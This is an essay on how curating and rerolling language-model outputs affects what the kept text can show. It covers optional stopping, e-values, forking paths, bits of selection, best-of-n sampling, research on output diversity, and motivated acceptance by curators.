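Many statisticians deny that optional stopping weakens evidence. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation" (quoted in Rouder 2014, *Optional stopping*). On their view, a researcher may collect data until they have proved the point or run out of money or patience. If they are right, the inflated false-positive rates are a defect of significance tests, and a curator who stops rerolling at a result they like might seem to have done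 nothing wrong.

The argument rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times and tails 5 times, with the last toss a tail. If the tosser had planned 20 tosses, the one-sided p-value (the chance of at least 15 heads from a fair coin) is 0.021. If the tosser had planned to stop at the fifth tail, it is 0.0096, because different results would have counted as at least as extreme. Under either plan, the likelihood ratio is 13.7 in favour of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time over a fair coin.

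The stopping plan does not affect the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Let s be the probability that the tosser would have stopped when they did, given this exact sequence of tosses. The probability of the full record is s times the probability of the tosses. Since s depends only on what the tosser saw, it is the same under both hypotheses and cancels when the record's probability under one is divided by its probability under the other.

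Rouder checked the claim by simulation. Each simulated experiment had an equal chance of having no effect or an effect of a set size. For optional stopping, the program generated observations until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or there were 25 observations. Rouder then grouped experiments that had ended with similar odds and counted how many had come from each hypothesis. If the odds were accurate, then among experiments ending at 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, those with no effect should have been about 3.5 times as common as those with one. With a fixed sample size, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6. The odds were also accurate with optional stopping, to within the error of the simulation.

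The odds were also accurate when sampling stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, although this stopping rule gave a false-positive rate of 11.5%. When there was no real effect, the experiments that stopped this way clustered at odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of an effect. Someone reading the odds would have treated those results as weak evidence, even though the p-values would have led to a claim of discovery.

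### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo draws the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) recalls hearing Good tell the joke about the plane repeatedly and asking him why the lesson wasn't "that the Bayesian is allowed to cheat". A significance tester who stops optionally has to report the inflated error rate, whereas a Bayesian can leave out the stopping rule. For Mayo, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Sampling until the result is significant can end only in a significant result, so it doesn't test the claim severely. Armitage had made a similar complaint in 1959 about a researcher who deliberately stops when the result is far from the hypothesis under test: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

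Bayesians have answered that if the stopping rule affects the evidence, then evidence depends on the researcher's private intentions. Mayo replies that the stopping rule changes which results the experiment could have produced, and that this is a fact about the experiment regardless of what the researcher intended.

Whether a researcher can force a Bayesian to a false conclusion depends on the Bayesian's prior, the probabilities they start with. *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) shows that under standard assumptions, nobody can design an experiment that is certain to raise a Bayesian's probability for a chosen hypothesis. If some results would raise it, others must lower it. This guarantee can fail for unusual priors, including some that spread belief evenly over an infinite range. Mayo gives an example with an evenly spread prior, in which a researcher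 samples until the Bayesian's 95% interval for an effect excludes zero. This is sure to happen eventually, even if the true effect is zero.

Another reply, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017), comes from statisticians sympathetic to Bayesian methods. They accept Rouder's simulations but question what they show. Where a hypothesis allows a range of effects, Rouder drew the true effect from the same prior that the analysis used. In practice, though, researchers often use a default prior chosen for mathematical convenience. A common choice for the size of an effect is the Cauchy distribution, which makes very large values fairly likely. De Heide and Grünwald give the example of a fertilizer for corn that normally grows to two metres. Under a standard Cauchy prior, the fertilizer has a better than one in twenty chance of adding six metres or more.

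De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulations with the effect fixed at a plausible value instead of drawn from the prior. The odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much more inaccurate with optional stopping. They conclude that optional stopping is safe in Rouder's sense for people who believe their priors enough to bet on them, and that most practising Bayesians don't.

This reply applies especially to curators. If a curator has made up the two support rates in the 40-and-10 example, those rates are much like a default prior, and the more freely the curator stops, the more an error in them can matter.

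### What the objection requires of a curator

Edwards, Lindman and Savage held that the reason for stopping is irrelevant once all the data are reported. Even if they were entirely right, their argument would not cover ordinary rerolling, in which the curator leaves out the rejected outputs. The coin tosser in the example reports 15 heads and 5 tails, while a tosser who behaved like a curator would report only one head.

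With a complete record there is one history, so the factor s is the same on both sides and cancels. A reader who sees only a favourable text has to add up the probabilities of every history that could have led to it: success on the first draw, one failure and then success, two failures and then success, and so on. Each probability depends on whether the view is true, so their sum can too. The stopping rule determines which histories belong in the sum, so it no longer cancels. For a curator who never gives up, the sum is 1 whether the view is true or false, as long as the model sometimes produces a favourable text.

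A Bayesian reader with a full record of the draws can ignore the curator's intentions. Deleting draws brings back the problem Bayesians hoped to avoid, because the reader then needs to know what the curator would have accepted and how long they would have continued, and even the curator may not know this.

A severe tester needs the record of tries just as much. If the view is false and the support rate is 10%, the first try produces a favourable text 10% of the time, and at least one of the first three tries does so about 27% of the time. The curator was bound to get a favourable text eventually, but the number of tries still gives the severe tester a test that the view could have failed. The two schools would calculate different numbers from the record and might disagree about which number matters, but neither could calculate anything useful from the kept text alone.

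### Stopping at any time

A curator who keeps the record can have both the freedom that Bayesians want and the error control that Armitage wanted. The curator starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it after every draw. In the 40-and-10 example, the multiplier is 4 for a favourable draw and 2/3 for any other.

It helps to think of the total as money in a game. The curator starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the model favours the view only 10% of the time. If that claim is correct, the average multiplier is

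0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

so the game is fair, and the curator can't expect to make money by any choice of when to leave. Suppose the curator decides to leave on reaching £20. If the chance of ever getting there is P, the curator's average winnings are at least 20 × P. In a fair game without borrowing, they can't average more than the £1 that the curator brought. So P is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the game lasts.

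This bound is Ville's inequality. In general, the chance that such a total ever reaches a number c is at most 1/c. Statisticians call a quantity like this total an e-value if it can't be negative and its average is at most 1 when the claim under test is true. They call the guarantee anytime-valid because it holds no matter when or why the researcher stops. A curator may stop after getting an essay they love, or for an unrelated reason, and may resume the next day from the same total.

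In this example, if the 10% rate holds, the chance of ever reaching 20 is a little under 3%, which is lower than the bound. This is because the total tends to jump well past 20. Two favourable draws in a row bring it to 16, and a third takes it to 64. If the rate is really 40%, the total is certain to reach 20 eventually, after about twelve draws on average.

The running total is also the likelihood ratio a Bayesian would calculate. De Heide and Grünwald explain that the two always agree when the claim specifies exact probabilities, as "the support rate is 10%" does. They usually differ when a Bayesian test averages over the many possibilities that a vaguer claim allows. In this case the curator can safely widen the claim to "at most 10%", because the average multiplier is below 1 at lower rates.

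The guarantee holds only if the curator sets both multipliers before seeing the draw and decides whether a text counts as favourable without considering the effect on the total. Running the test on five prompts and reporting only the highest total would be selective reporting again. If all five prompts have a 10% rate, the chance that at least one total reaches 20 can be as high as 23%. The curator can report the average of the five totals instead, because an average of e-values is itself an e-value.

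Above all, every draw has to count. A curator who keeps three favourable continuations and deletes the rest will again get a false total of 64, which appears to pass the standard of 20 easily. With the unfavourable draws deleted, every recorded round multiplies the money by 4, so anyone who keeps drawing until they have three favourable continuations will pass 20, whatever the model's real rate. At a support rate of 10%, this takes 30 draws on average. Including the other 27 draws reduces the total to 64 × (2/3)²⁷, or about 0.001.

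### What the running total measures

If the total reaches 20, the curator has good evidence that the model favours the view more than 10% of the time on that prompt. To treat this as evidence that the view is true, the curator also needs the assumption behind the two rates, that the model would have favoured the view no more than 10% of the time if the view were false.

Suppose instead that the model favours moral realism in 40% of its continuations whether or not moral realism is true. A curator who records every draw and follows every rule will still pass a likelihood ratio of 20 after a dozen or so draws, and will be right to reject the claim that the rate is 10%. But the correct likelihood ratio for moral realism is 1 for every draw, so the curator's confidence in it should not change.

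The total tends to grow at any rate above about 23%, not only at 40%, because the occasional multiplications by 4 outweigh the more frequent multiplications by 2/3. If a model favours the view in a quarter of its continuations regardless of the truth, the total will eventually pass 20, and later a million. More sampling makes the curator surer of the model's rate but provides no new evidence about moral realism.

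For a factual question, a curator could estimate the missing rate by asking the model similar questions with known answers and counting how often it supports a false answer. For moral realism, the curator has to assume the rate, and the sampling can't correct a wrong assumption.

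## Choices made after reading the output, and how they add up

A record of every draw doesn't always reveal whether the curator would have rerolled a text they disagreed with. If the first continuation happens to agree with them, they keep it, and the record contains a single draw. The record would look the same if they had resolved to keep the first draw whatever it argued.

### One test that depended on the data

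The same problem arises in statistics with forking paths, where a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes this from fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. It writes the result as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, T is the test and φ(y) is the set of data-dependent choices about what to exclude, combine and compare.

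One of their cases is a study by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts than women at other points in their menstrual cycle. The result was significant with the two colours combined. The theory linked red and similar shades to sexual attractiveness, so an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fit it. The choice of days was equally flexible. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 with all the other days. Another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days and cited published research as their reason.

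Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test "one specific hypothesis". Gelman and Loken believed them, but answered that one hypothesis about the world can match many patterns in the data. A researcher sees only one dataset, and each decision follows naturally from it, so "whatever route you take seems predetermined". When Tracy and Beall objected to the paper, Gelman (2014) quoted them on his blog and repeated that running a single analysis doesn't rule the problem out.

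Gelman and Loken had more sympathy for another possible defence. A paper ought to report what the data showed, so different data would naturally have led to a different paper. They accepted this, but the p-value then loses its meaning and the finding becomes exploratory, a reason to look further. They also thought that forking paths would matter little in large samples with big effects and precise measurements. A single essay from a varied base model is close to the opposite case, since it is a sample of one from a source that could easily have produced something else.

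### The curator who accepts the first draw

A curator who wants support for moral realism has several ways to deal with an essay that argues against it. The obvious one is to reroll. If the essay defends realism for four paragraphs and turns against it in the fifth, they can cut the fifth as rambling. They can edit "this objection succeeds" to "this objection seems to succeed" and let the model continue from there. Or they can leave the text alone and reinterpret it, perhaps by deciding that the model was playing a sceptic, or that realism must be strong if this is the best case against it.

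None of these choices needs to feel like cheating. Rubin (2017), writing on *the garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it makes the scale less consistent in the sample at hand. Cutting a paragraph from an output because it fits badly with the rest follows much the same rule, and the paragraph that fits worst may be the one that contradicts the others. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman wrote that he sees little difference between choices in processing data and choices in analysing it. Both let the researcher respond to what they have seen.

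Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to notice. Gelman and Loken describe an experiment on extrasensory perception in which students guessed the future positions of erotic pictures correctly more often than chance would predict. If the students had scored below chance, the researchers could have said that arousal interfered with an ability that otherwise worked. Similarly, if a curator explains away contrary essays as the model being cautious, any essay can support the curator's theory.

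These unused options affect the evidence in different ways. In the earlier example, 40% of the model's continuations favour a view if it is true and 10% do if it is false. If the first draw is plainly favourable, its likelihood ratio is 4 whatever the curator had planned for a second draw, because that plan doesn't change how often the first draw is favourable. A severe tester would still object that the session was almost certain to end with a favourable text.

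A curator's willingness to trim or reinterpret outputs changes which texts count as favourable, so Bayesians have to worry about it too. Suppose the curator would have found a way to count half of the other continuations as support. A first draw would then seem supportive 70% of the time if the view is true (40% plus half of 60%) and 55% of the time if it is false (10% plus half of 90%). A curator who reports only that "the text supported the view" should claim a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. They can claim the full ratio of 4 only if they show that the text meets a standard they fixed before reading it.

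### Writing the rule down first

The remedy this suggests is to write down, before sampling, what would count as a contrary output and what will happen to it. For the essay on moral realism, the note might read:

> An essay is contrary if its last paragraph denies that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. I keep a contrary essay and build on it as I would a favourable one, cutting only repeated or garbled sentences.

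The plan doesn't have to be neutral. "I will draw up to ten essays and keep the first favourable one" is an acceptable entry, because readers can work out that a model with a 20% support rate would give this curator a favourable essay 89% of the time. Problems arise when the plan is missing or vague, or when the curator can't write one. A curator who doesn't know what a contrary essay would look like has no grounds for saying that they didn't get one.

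Gelman and Loken similarly challenged researchers who insist that they would have analysed any data in the same way. They asked why such researchers don't register their rules if the rules exist beforehand. They found the researchers' claim implausible, partly because people in the same field kept making different choices.

Here curators have an advantage over psychologists. Gelman and Loken can only argue about what Beall and Tracy would have done with other data, because nobody can easily rerun the study. A curator can draw ten more continuations from the same prompt in a minute or two and note what they would have done with each. If they would have kept all the favourable ones and found fault with most of the others, they have measured how much their acceptance rule depends on the result. The check is imperfect because people may judge more fairly than usual when they know they are checking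 themselves, and someone else could do the sorting more reliably.

Not every session needs this discipline. Gelman wrote in 2018 that his preferred solution was not a single preregistered comparison, and he and Loken say that in their own work they often thought of patterns only after looking at the data. A novelist rerolling a scene isn't testing a hypothesis. Someone who uses a model to find ideas can follow whatever turns up, as long as they don't later treat the fact that it turned up as support. No written plan covers everything, because varied models produce texts that nobody foresaw. When that happens, the curator can at least note that they made the decision after reading.

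### How choices accumulate in a branching text

The choices so far concern one text from one prompt. In a tool such as Loom, the curator chooses again every paragraph or so, and each accepted paragraph joins the prompt for the next. The probability of ending up with a particular text x₁ … xₖ, built from k segments, is the product of the rejection-sampling formula at each branch point:

q(x₁ … xₖ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) aᵢ(xᵢ) / Zᵢ

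Here aᵢ is the acceptance rule at branch point i and Zᵢ is the share of continuations that the curator would accept there. Dividing by Zᵢ makes the accepted texts more likely than if the model wrote alone, and these increases multiply across branch points.

If a curator accepts one continuation in five at each of 40 branch points, the whole text takes about 200 draws. Without a curator, the model would produce an acceptable continuation at all 40 points with probability 0.2⁴⁰, so someone who generated complete texts and kept only the acceptable ones would need to generate about 9 × 10²⁷ to get one. Choosing as the text grows therefore lets a curator reach texts that the model would almost never write alone.

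Curation helps improve a text's quality as much as it helps steer its opinions. Reynolds and McDonell found that users could keep long stories consistent through curation, although GPT-3 could process only a limited stretch of text at once. They also noted that at some branch points a model gives its top token a probability above 99%, and forcing a different one produces incoherent text, while at others it spreads the probability over several good options. They described an algorithm that branches only where the model is uncertain, and the resulting trees alternate between stretches with almost no choice and points where the story could go many ways. A count of branch points should therefore leave out the places where the curator had nothing to choose.

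### Bits of selection

A LessWrong commenter proposed a way to measure how much of a curated GPT-3 text was due to the curator. At each step, the curator divides the model's possible continuations into two halves of equal total probability, then either chooses a half, which counts as one bit, or lets a coin toss decide, which counts as zero. Each choice doubles the probability of every text in the chosen half, so ten choices multiply the final text's probability by 1,024.

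Nobody can inspect all the possible continuations of a paragraph, so the commenter added a practical version. The curator counts two bits, generates three paragraphs, and then either picks one or goes back to the previous position. Two bits is the information in a free choice among four equally likely options.

The quantity that the commenter wanted to track is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution of kept texts, q, with the model's own distribution, p:

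bits of selection = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

For each text, q/p is the factor by which curation raised or lowered its probability. The formula averages the logarithm of that factor over the texts the curator keeps. If the curator keeps everything, every factor is 1 and the average is zero bits.

For a curator who samples until a text passes a fixed threshold, the sum is easy. If a share a of the model's continuations would pass, each of those becomes 1/a times as probable and the rest become impossible, so the cost is

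log₂(1/a) bits.

A threshold that one text in five passes adds 2.32 bits. A less strict rule adds fewer bits for the same number of draws. The earlier curator, who kept 90% of favourable essays, 10% of neutral ones and no opposed ones, accepted 24% of draws overall. A strict threshold with a 24% acceptance rate would add 2.06 bits, but the curator's rule adds only about 1.1 because it accepts some neutral essays and rejects some favourable ones.

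Other curators generate a fixed number of continuations and keep the best. Machine learning researchers call this best-of-n sampling, and its usual formula is

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

where a nat is a unit of about 1.44 bits. The subtraction is there because the best of five draws need not be very good. A continuation in the model's top fifth turns up in a batch of five only about 67% of the time, and in the other 33% of batches the curator settles for something worse. Someone with a threshold would have carried on.

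The table compares the two rules at the same average number of draws.

| Average draws per branch point | Threshold: bits per branch point | Threshold: bits over 40 | Best of n: bits per branch point | Best of n: bits over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.28 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 93 | 1.17 | 47 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 173 | 2.95 | 118 |

At five draws each, the open-ended rule selects about twice as hard as the fixed batch. The texts it selects also beat a fresh draw more often. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the best of n beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 83% for five. A text that passed a one-in-five threshold does so 90% of the time, if the curator's ranking has no ties.

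The 93 bits can be compared with the amount of selection needed to make a model's output end with a particular view. If 1 in 1,000 continuations favours the view, a procedure that always ends with it needs at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Making the view as likely as not takes about 4. Even the mildest rule in the table, choosing the better of two continuations at each of 40 branch points, can use 11 bits. A curator could also use 10 by rejecting only the 16% of continuations least friendly to the view at each branch point, which takes about 1.2 draws each time, and would hardly think of this as rerolling. But 10 bits is a minimum, and a curator who can't tell early on which paragraphs will lead towards the view will need more.

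### What the count leaves out

The number of bits depends on the curator's rule for accepting a text, not on how many draws a particular session took. A curator with a one-in-five threshold who accepts the first draw has still applied 2.32 bits of selection, because they would have rejected four texts out of five. This is Gelman and Loken's point in another form. The number of draws at a single branch point is therefore weak evidence of how selective the curator is. An average over many branch points is more useful, and 40 acceptances in 200 draws would suggest a threshold of about one in five.

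A total also doesn't show what the curator selected for. Suppose a curator rejects half of all continuations for clumsy prose, two-fifths of the rest for contradicting the story so far, and a third of what remains for leaning away from the view they favour. They accept one in five overall, which is 2.32 bits of selection per branch point: 1.00 for style, 0.74 for consistency and 0.58 for opinion. Over 40 branch points, opinion accounts for 23 of the 93 bits, still more than twice the minimum needed to select a view that the model would express one time in a thousand. The bits divide this cleanly only if style and opinion are unrelated. If the model writes better prose when it argues for realism, a curator who cares only about prose will push the text towards realism without meaning to.

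Edits can be measured on the same scale. Replacing a word with one that the model would have put there 1 time in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of steering, roughly as much as four rounds of sampling at a one-in-five threshold. A record that includes rerolls but not edits can therefore miss most of the steering. Reinterpreting the output adds no bits, because it changes what the curator believes, not the text.

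The count is most misleading when early choices shape later ones. If 20% of openings favour realism, and 90% of continuations from those openings also favour it, a curator who wants a favourable ten-paragraph essay needs about five draws for the opening and 1.1 for each of the other nine paragraphs. The record then shows nine favourable paragraphs after the opening, with hardly any rerolls. If the curator treated those nine as separate favourable draws in the 40-and-10 example, the combined ratio would be 4⁹, or about 262,000. But the model would probably have continued a favourable opening in the same direction whether or not realism was true, so the true ratio for those paragraphs is close to 1.

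Later paragraphs provide some evidence for a view if the argument would have been harder to continue had the view been false, as with a proof that must reach its last line. Otherwise, finding out whether the model would produce the same view independently requires going back to the original prompt and sampling again.

### How much the model leaves to choose

This arithmetic assumes that the model produces meaningfully different outputs. If it doesn't, the curator doesn't decide which view survives, because no acceptance rule can select a text that the model never produces.

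The best-of-n formula doesn't account for this limit. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one of which the curator prefers. The formula gives 5.2 bits for taking the best of 100, but the true figure can't exceed one bit, since the curator can at most raise the probability of getting the preferred output from one half to one. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice in a batch. That is usually true of a paragraph's exact wording, but it may be far from true of the idea the paragraph expresses.

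Tuned models repeat ideas the most. The paper *Verbalized Sampling* offers one explanation. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, the people who rate outputs during tuning prefer familiar text, so a model trained on their ratings concentrates on typical answers. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that a user who wants a joke about coffee ask for five jokes with a probability for each, then pick from the list according to those probabilities, instead of asking for one joke and rerolling.

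Asking for probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking for many answers at once, and found it did about as well or slightly worse. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. With either request, a model can evidently list answers that a curator might need many rerolls to see. But a deliberately varied list is poor evidence of the support rate. If a user asks for five different positions on moral realism and one is favourable, that doesn't mean the model would favour realism in 20% of rerolls.

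The best-known measurement of repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, drew 50 responses to each, and converted every response to a list of numbers representing its meaning to score how similar the responses were. The average similarity among a model's responses to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Switching models added little variety, as responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

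*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that responses to unrelated requests make a weak comparison, because any two answers to the same question will share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some repetition, though less than the original comparison suggests. Nobody has yet measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be.

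As part of that dispute, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The rest included thieves, weavers, fires and glaciers, but many of these came from a few models that answered with several metaphors at once. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. At that rate, a curator who wanted something other than a river would need about seven draws on average. Getting a particular metaphor with a 1% share would take an average of 100.

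Asking for something startling or less clichéd made the responses more varied. Across 12 topics, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. So a better prompt can make a rare idea easier to reach, but there is less evidence that it adds new ones.

Raising the temperature is a poorer substitute. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that tuning makes the setting nearly useless, and best-of sampling less effective as a result. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines why, using 14 models. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. At a typical step, a few acceptable tokens have most of the probability, and the many other acceptable ones rank much lower, mixed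 in with tokens that would spoil the text. A higher temperature moves probability to both of these lower-ranked groups, and much of it goes to the bad tokens. Cutting off the tail removes the bad tokens along with good ones. The paper proves that these losses multiply over the length of a text. For example, if a cutoff kept 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 40 steps, only about 1.5% of acceptable texts could still be generated.

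Base models give a curator much more to choose from than tuned models do. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues estimated about 6.9 effectively different outputs for the Olmo 3 base model and 2.6 for the fully tuned models. If the alternatives were equally likely, choosing one would take 2.8 bits of information with the base model and 1.4 with the tuned ones. On grade-school mathematics, the estimate for the tuned models fell to 1.3 effectively different outputs, so sixteen samples differed little in meaning. Variety matters less in mathematics, because the curator only wants the right answer.

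The figures for contested questions are more relevant to moral realism. On a set of value-laden prompts, the Olmo models tuned to reason step by step lost 78% of the base model's variety of meaning. Their answers still tended to contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. The models tuned for ordinary instructions became more uniform in position as well as in meaning. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the variety. Models tuned by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers or preference pairs, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average across all tasks, so the narrowing depends on how developers tune a model.

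For some questions, rerolling gives a curator nothing to choose between, because the model's answers are all effectively the same. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that a language model gave only one distinct response to each of 10 questions out of 193 from opinion surveys. Asking it to answer as a particular kind of person often didn't help, and for a liberal persona the number rose to 17. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all of a tuned model's answers had the same meaning. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's tuning data. A curator who keeps getting lighthouse stories is therefore limited by a choice someone made about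 the tuning data before the session began.

Whether the curator decides which view the text expresses therefore depends on the model and the question. The curator has far more selection available than most opinions require when a varied base model offers 40 branch points, but may have almost none when a tuned model answers a question in one go. A long branching text from a tuned model falls in between. If each of 40 branch points offered two equally likely directions, together they would allow up to 40 bits of selection, but only if the directions differed in ways that mattered to the view. The studies here mostly compared separate answers to the same prompt, so they don't show how often directions differ in that way.

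A narrow model protects against one error, since two curators with opposite views can't both get the essay they want, but it makes another error easier to make. A curator who already holds the model's stock opinion will get it on every draw without trimming or rerolling, so they will have no selection to report. They may take the agreement between draws as strong support for the opinion, even if the model would have given that answer whether or not it was true.

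## What "feels right" responds to: preference, plausibility or truth

Few curators could write down why they keep one continuation and reroll another. They keep the one that feels right, and that feeling may depend on whether they agree with the text, how plausible it sounds, or whether it is true. The earlier examples were mostly based on the assumption that curators keep text they agree with. But some curators can recognize a correct answer when they see one, and they can use rerolling to search for it.

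### The acceptance rule as a detector

Suppose someone asks a model for a mathematical proof and rerolls until one looks right. A share c of the model's attempts are correct. The curator accepts correct proofs at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. The first proof they accept is then correct with probability

ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

The numerator is the chance that a draw is correct and the curator accepts it. The denominator is the chance that the curator accepts a draw. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a program that rerolls until an automatic checker, called a verifier, approves the output.

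The table shows how often the first accepted proof is correct for a curator who accepts 90% of correct proofs.

| Share of wrong proofs accepted (f) | Accuracy if 10% of draws are correct | Average draws | Accuracy if 1% of draws are correct | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 10.1 | 48% | 53 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 | 8% | 9.3 |
| 30% | 25% | 2.8 | 3% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |

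In the last row t equals f, so acceptance doesn't depend on correctness, and the accepted proof is no more likely to be right than an unselected one. More tries make the curator more likely to find an acceptable proof, but they don't make that proof more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't include the number of tries.

Accuracy depends on c and on the ratio of t to f. Multiplying the odds that a draw is correct by this ratio gives the odds that an accepted proof is correct. If one draw in ten is correct, the odds are 1 to 9, so the curator must be nine times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one to be right half the time. If one in a hundred is correct, they must be 99 times as likely. A careless curator also finishes sooner. At f = 30%, they have a proof they like after about three draws, while a careful curator at f = 1% needs about ten and may feel that the session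 is going badly.

If the model can't produce a correct proof, c is zero and every acceptance is a mistake. A curator with f = 1% who keeps drawing until a proof passes inspection will accept a wrong one after 100 draws on average. Someone who doesn't know whether the model can solve the problem should therefore trust a proof less the longer it took to find. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model gets the problem right 10% of the time and that it never does. With t = 90% and f = 1%, a proof that passes inspection on the first draw is 83% likely to be correct, while one that passes the same inspection on the thirtieth is 36% likely to be.

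In the moral realism example, the view was either true or false for the whole session, so the favourable essays' conclusions were either all right or all wrong. How strongly the essays supported the view depended on how much more often they would appear if it were true. With proofs, however, one session can produce both right and wrong draws, so a curator who can tell them apart gains by choosing.

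On a yes-or-no question, a curator who judges essays only by whether they agree with the conclusion gets no such gain, because the kept essay's conclusion is exactly as likely to be right as the curator's initial view. The detector formula can still apply to the essays' individual arguments, which may be sound or unsound whichever view is true.

### Wanting a particular answer

In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result than people hoping not to see it. Decision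 Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes an account of the experiment by another psychologist, Dan Gilbert.

Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from cards containing unflattering information, and let them stop turning cards over once they had made up their minds. In Gilbert's account, which Decision Science News also quotes, people who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him turned over a few and stopped. A curator who rerolls an unwelcome essay but immediately accepts a welcome one is doing much the same.

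Unwelcome news is often surprising too, which can be a good reason to look again. A patient may ask for a second opinion because the diagnosis is rare rather than because it is bad. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, used a task that separated how unwelcome a conclusion was from how surprising it was. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory, each of which made mostly the product it was named for. Each participant had "invested" in one type of factory and gained points for being in it or lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered. They also gained points for correct judgments and lost points for wrong ones, so favoring the factory they wanted could only lose them points.

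Participants still stopped sooner, and on less one-sided evidence, when they concluded that they were in the factory they wanted. They mistook 31% of unwanted factories for wanted ones, but only 25% of wanted factories for unwanted ones. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern.

Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a model in which evidence pushes a person from a starting point towards one of two thresholds. In the version that fitted best, people started slightly nearer the conclusion they wanted and gave more weight to evidence for it. More evidence can make up for a biased starting point, but less easily if the person also weighs that evidence unequally. By the same reasoning, a curator who reads more continuations before deciding won't necessarily decide more fairly.

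But the bias was fairly small. If half the factories were of the wanted type, those error rates imply that participants were right 71% of the time when they gave the welcome answer and 74% when they gave the unwelcome one. Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of answer. If a curator accepted outputs at the same rates, and 10% of the outputs were correct, the first accepted output would be correct 21% of the time at the welcome-answer rates and 24% at the unwelcome-answer rates. In both cases, most of the error would come from the curator's poor ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Bias could affect a curator more than it affected the participants, because most people don't care about factories and curators aren't paid to be accurate about moral realism.

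Motivation can also loosen a person's standard without making them clearly worse at telling correct from incorrect. In *The left inferior frontal gyrus is involved in adjusting response bias*, which reports a 2014 perception experiment, people were more willing to report a target when motivated, but their ability to distinguish targets from other stimuli did not change significantly. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a shift as large as the one in the positive-motivation condition, with no change in discrimination, would raise t from about 64% to 70% and f from about 20% to 25%. Because f rises proportionally more than t, a smaller share of what the person accepts would be correct.

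A person's motives may also affect what they look at. Across four experiments, *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* found that motivation affected people's answers and where they looked, and that their gaze explained the apparent differences in how well they saw. Similarly, a curator could skim an essay they agree with but read every word of one they disagree with.

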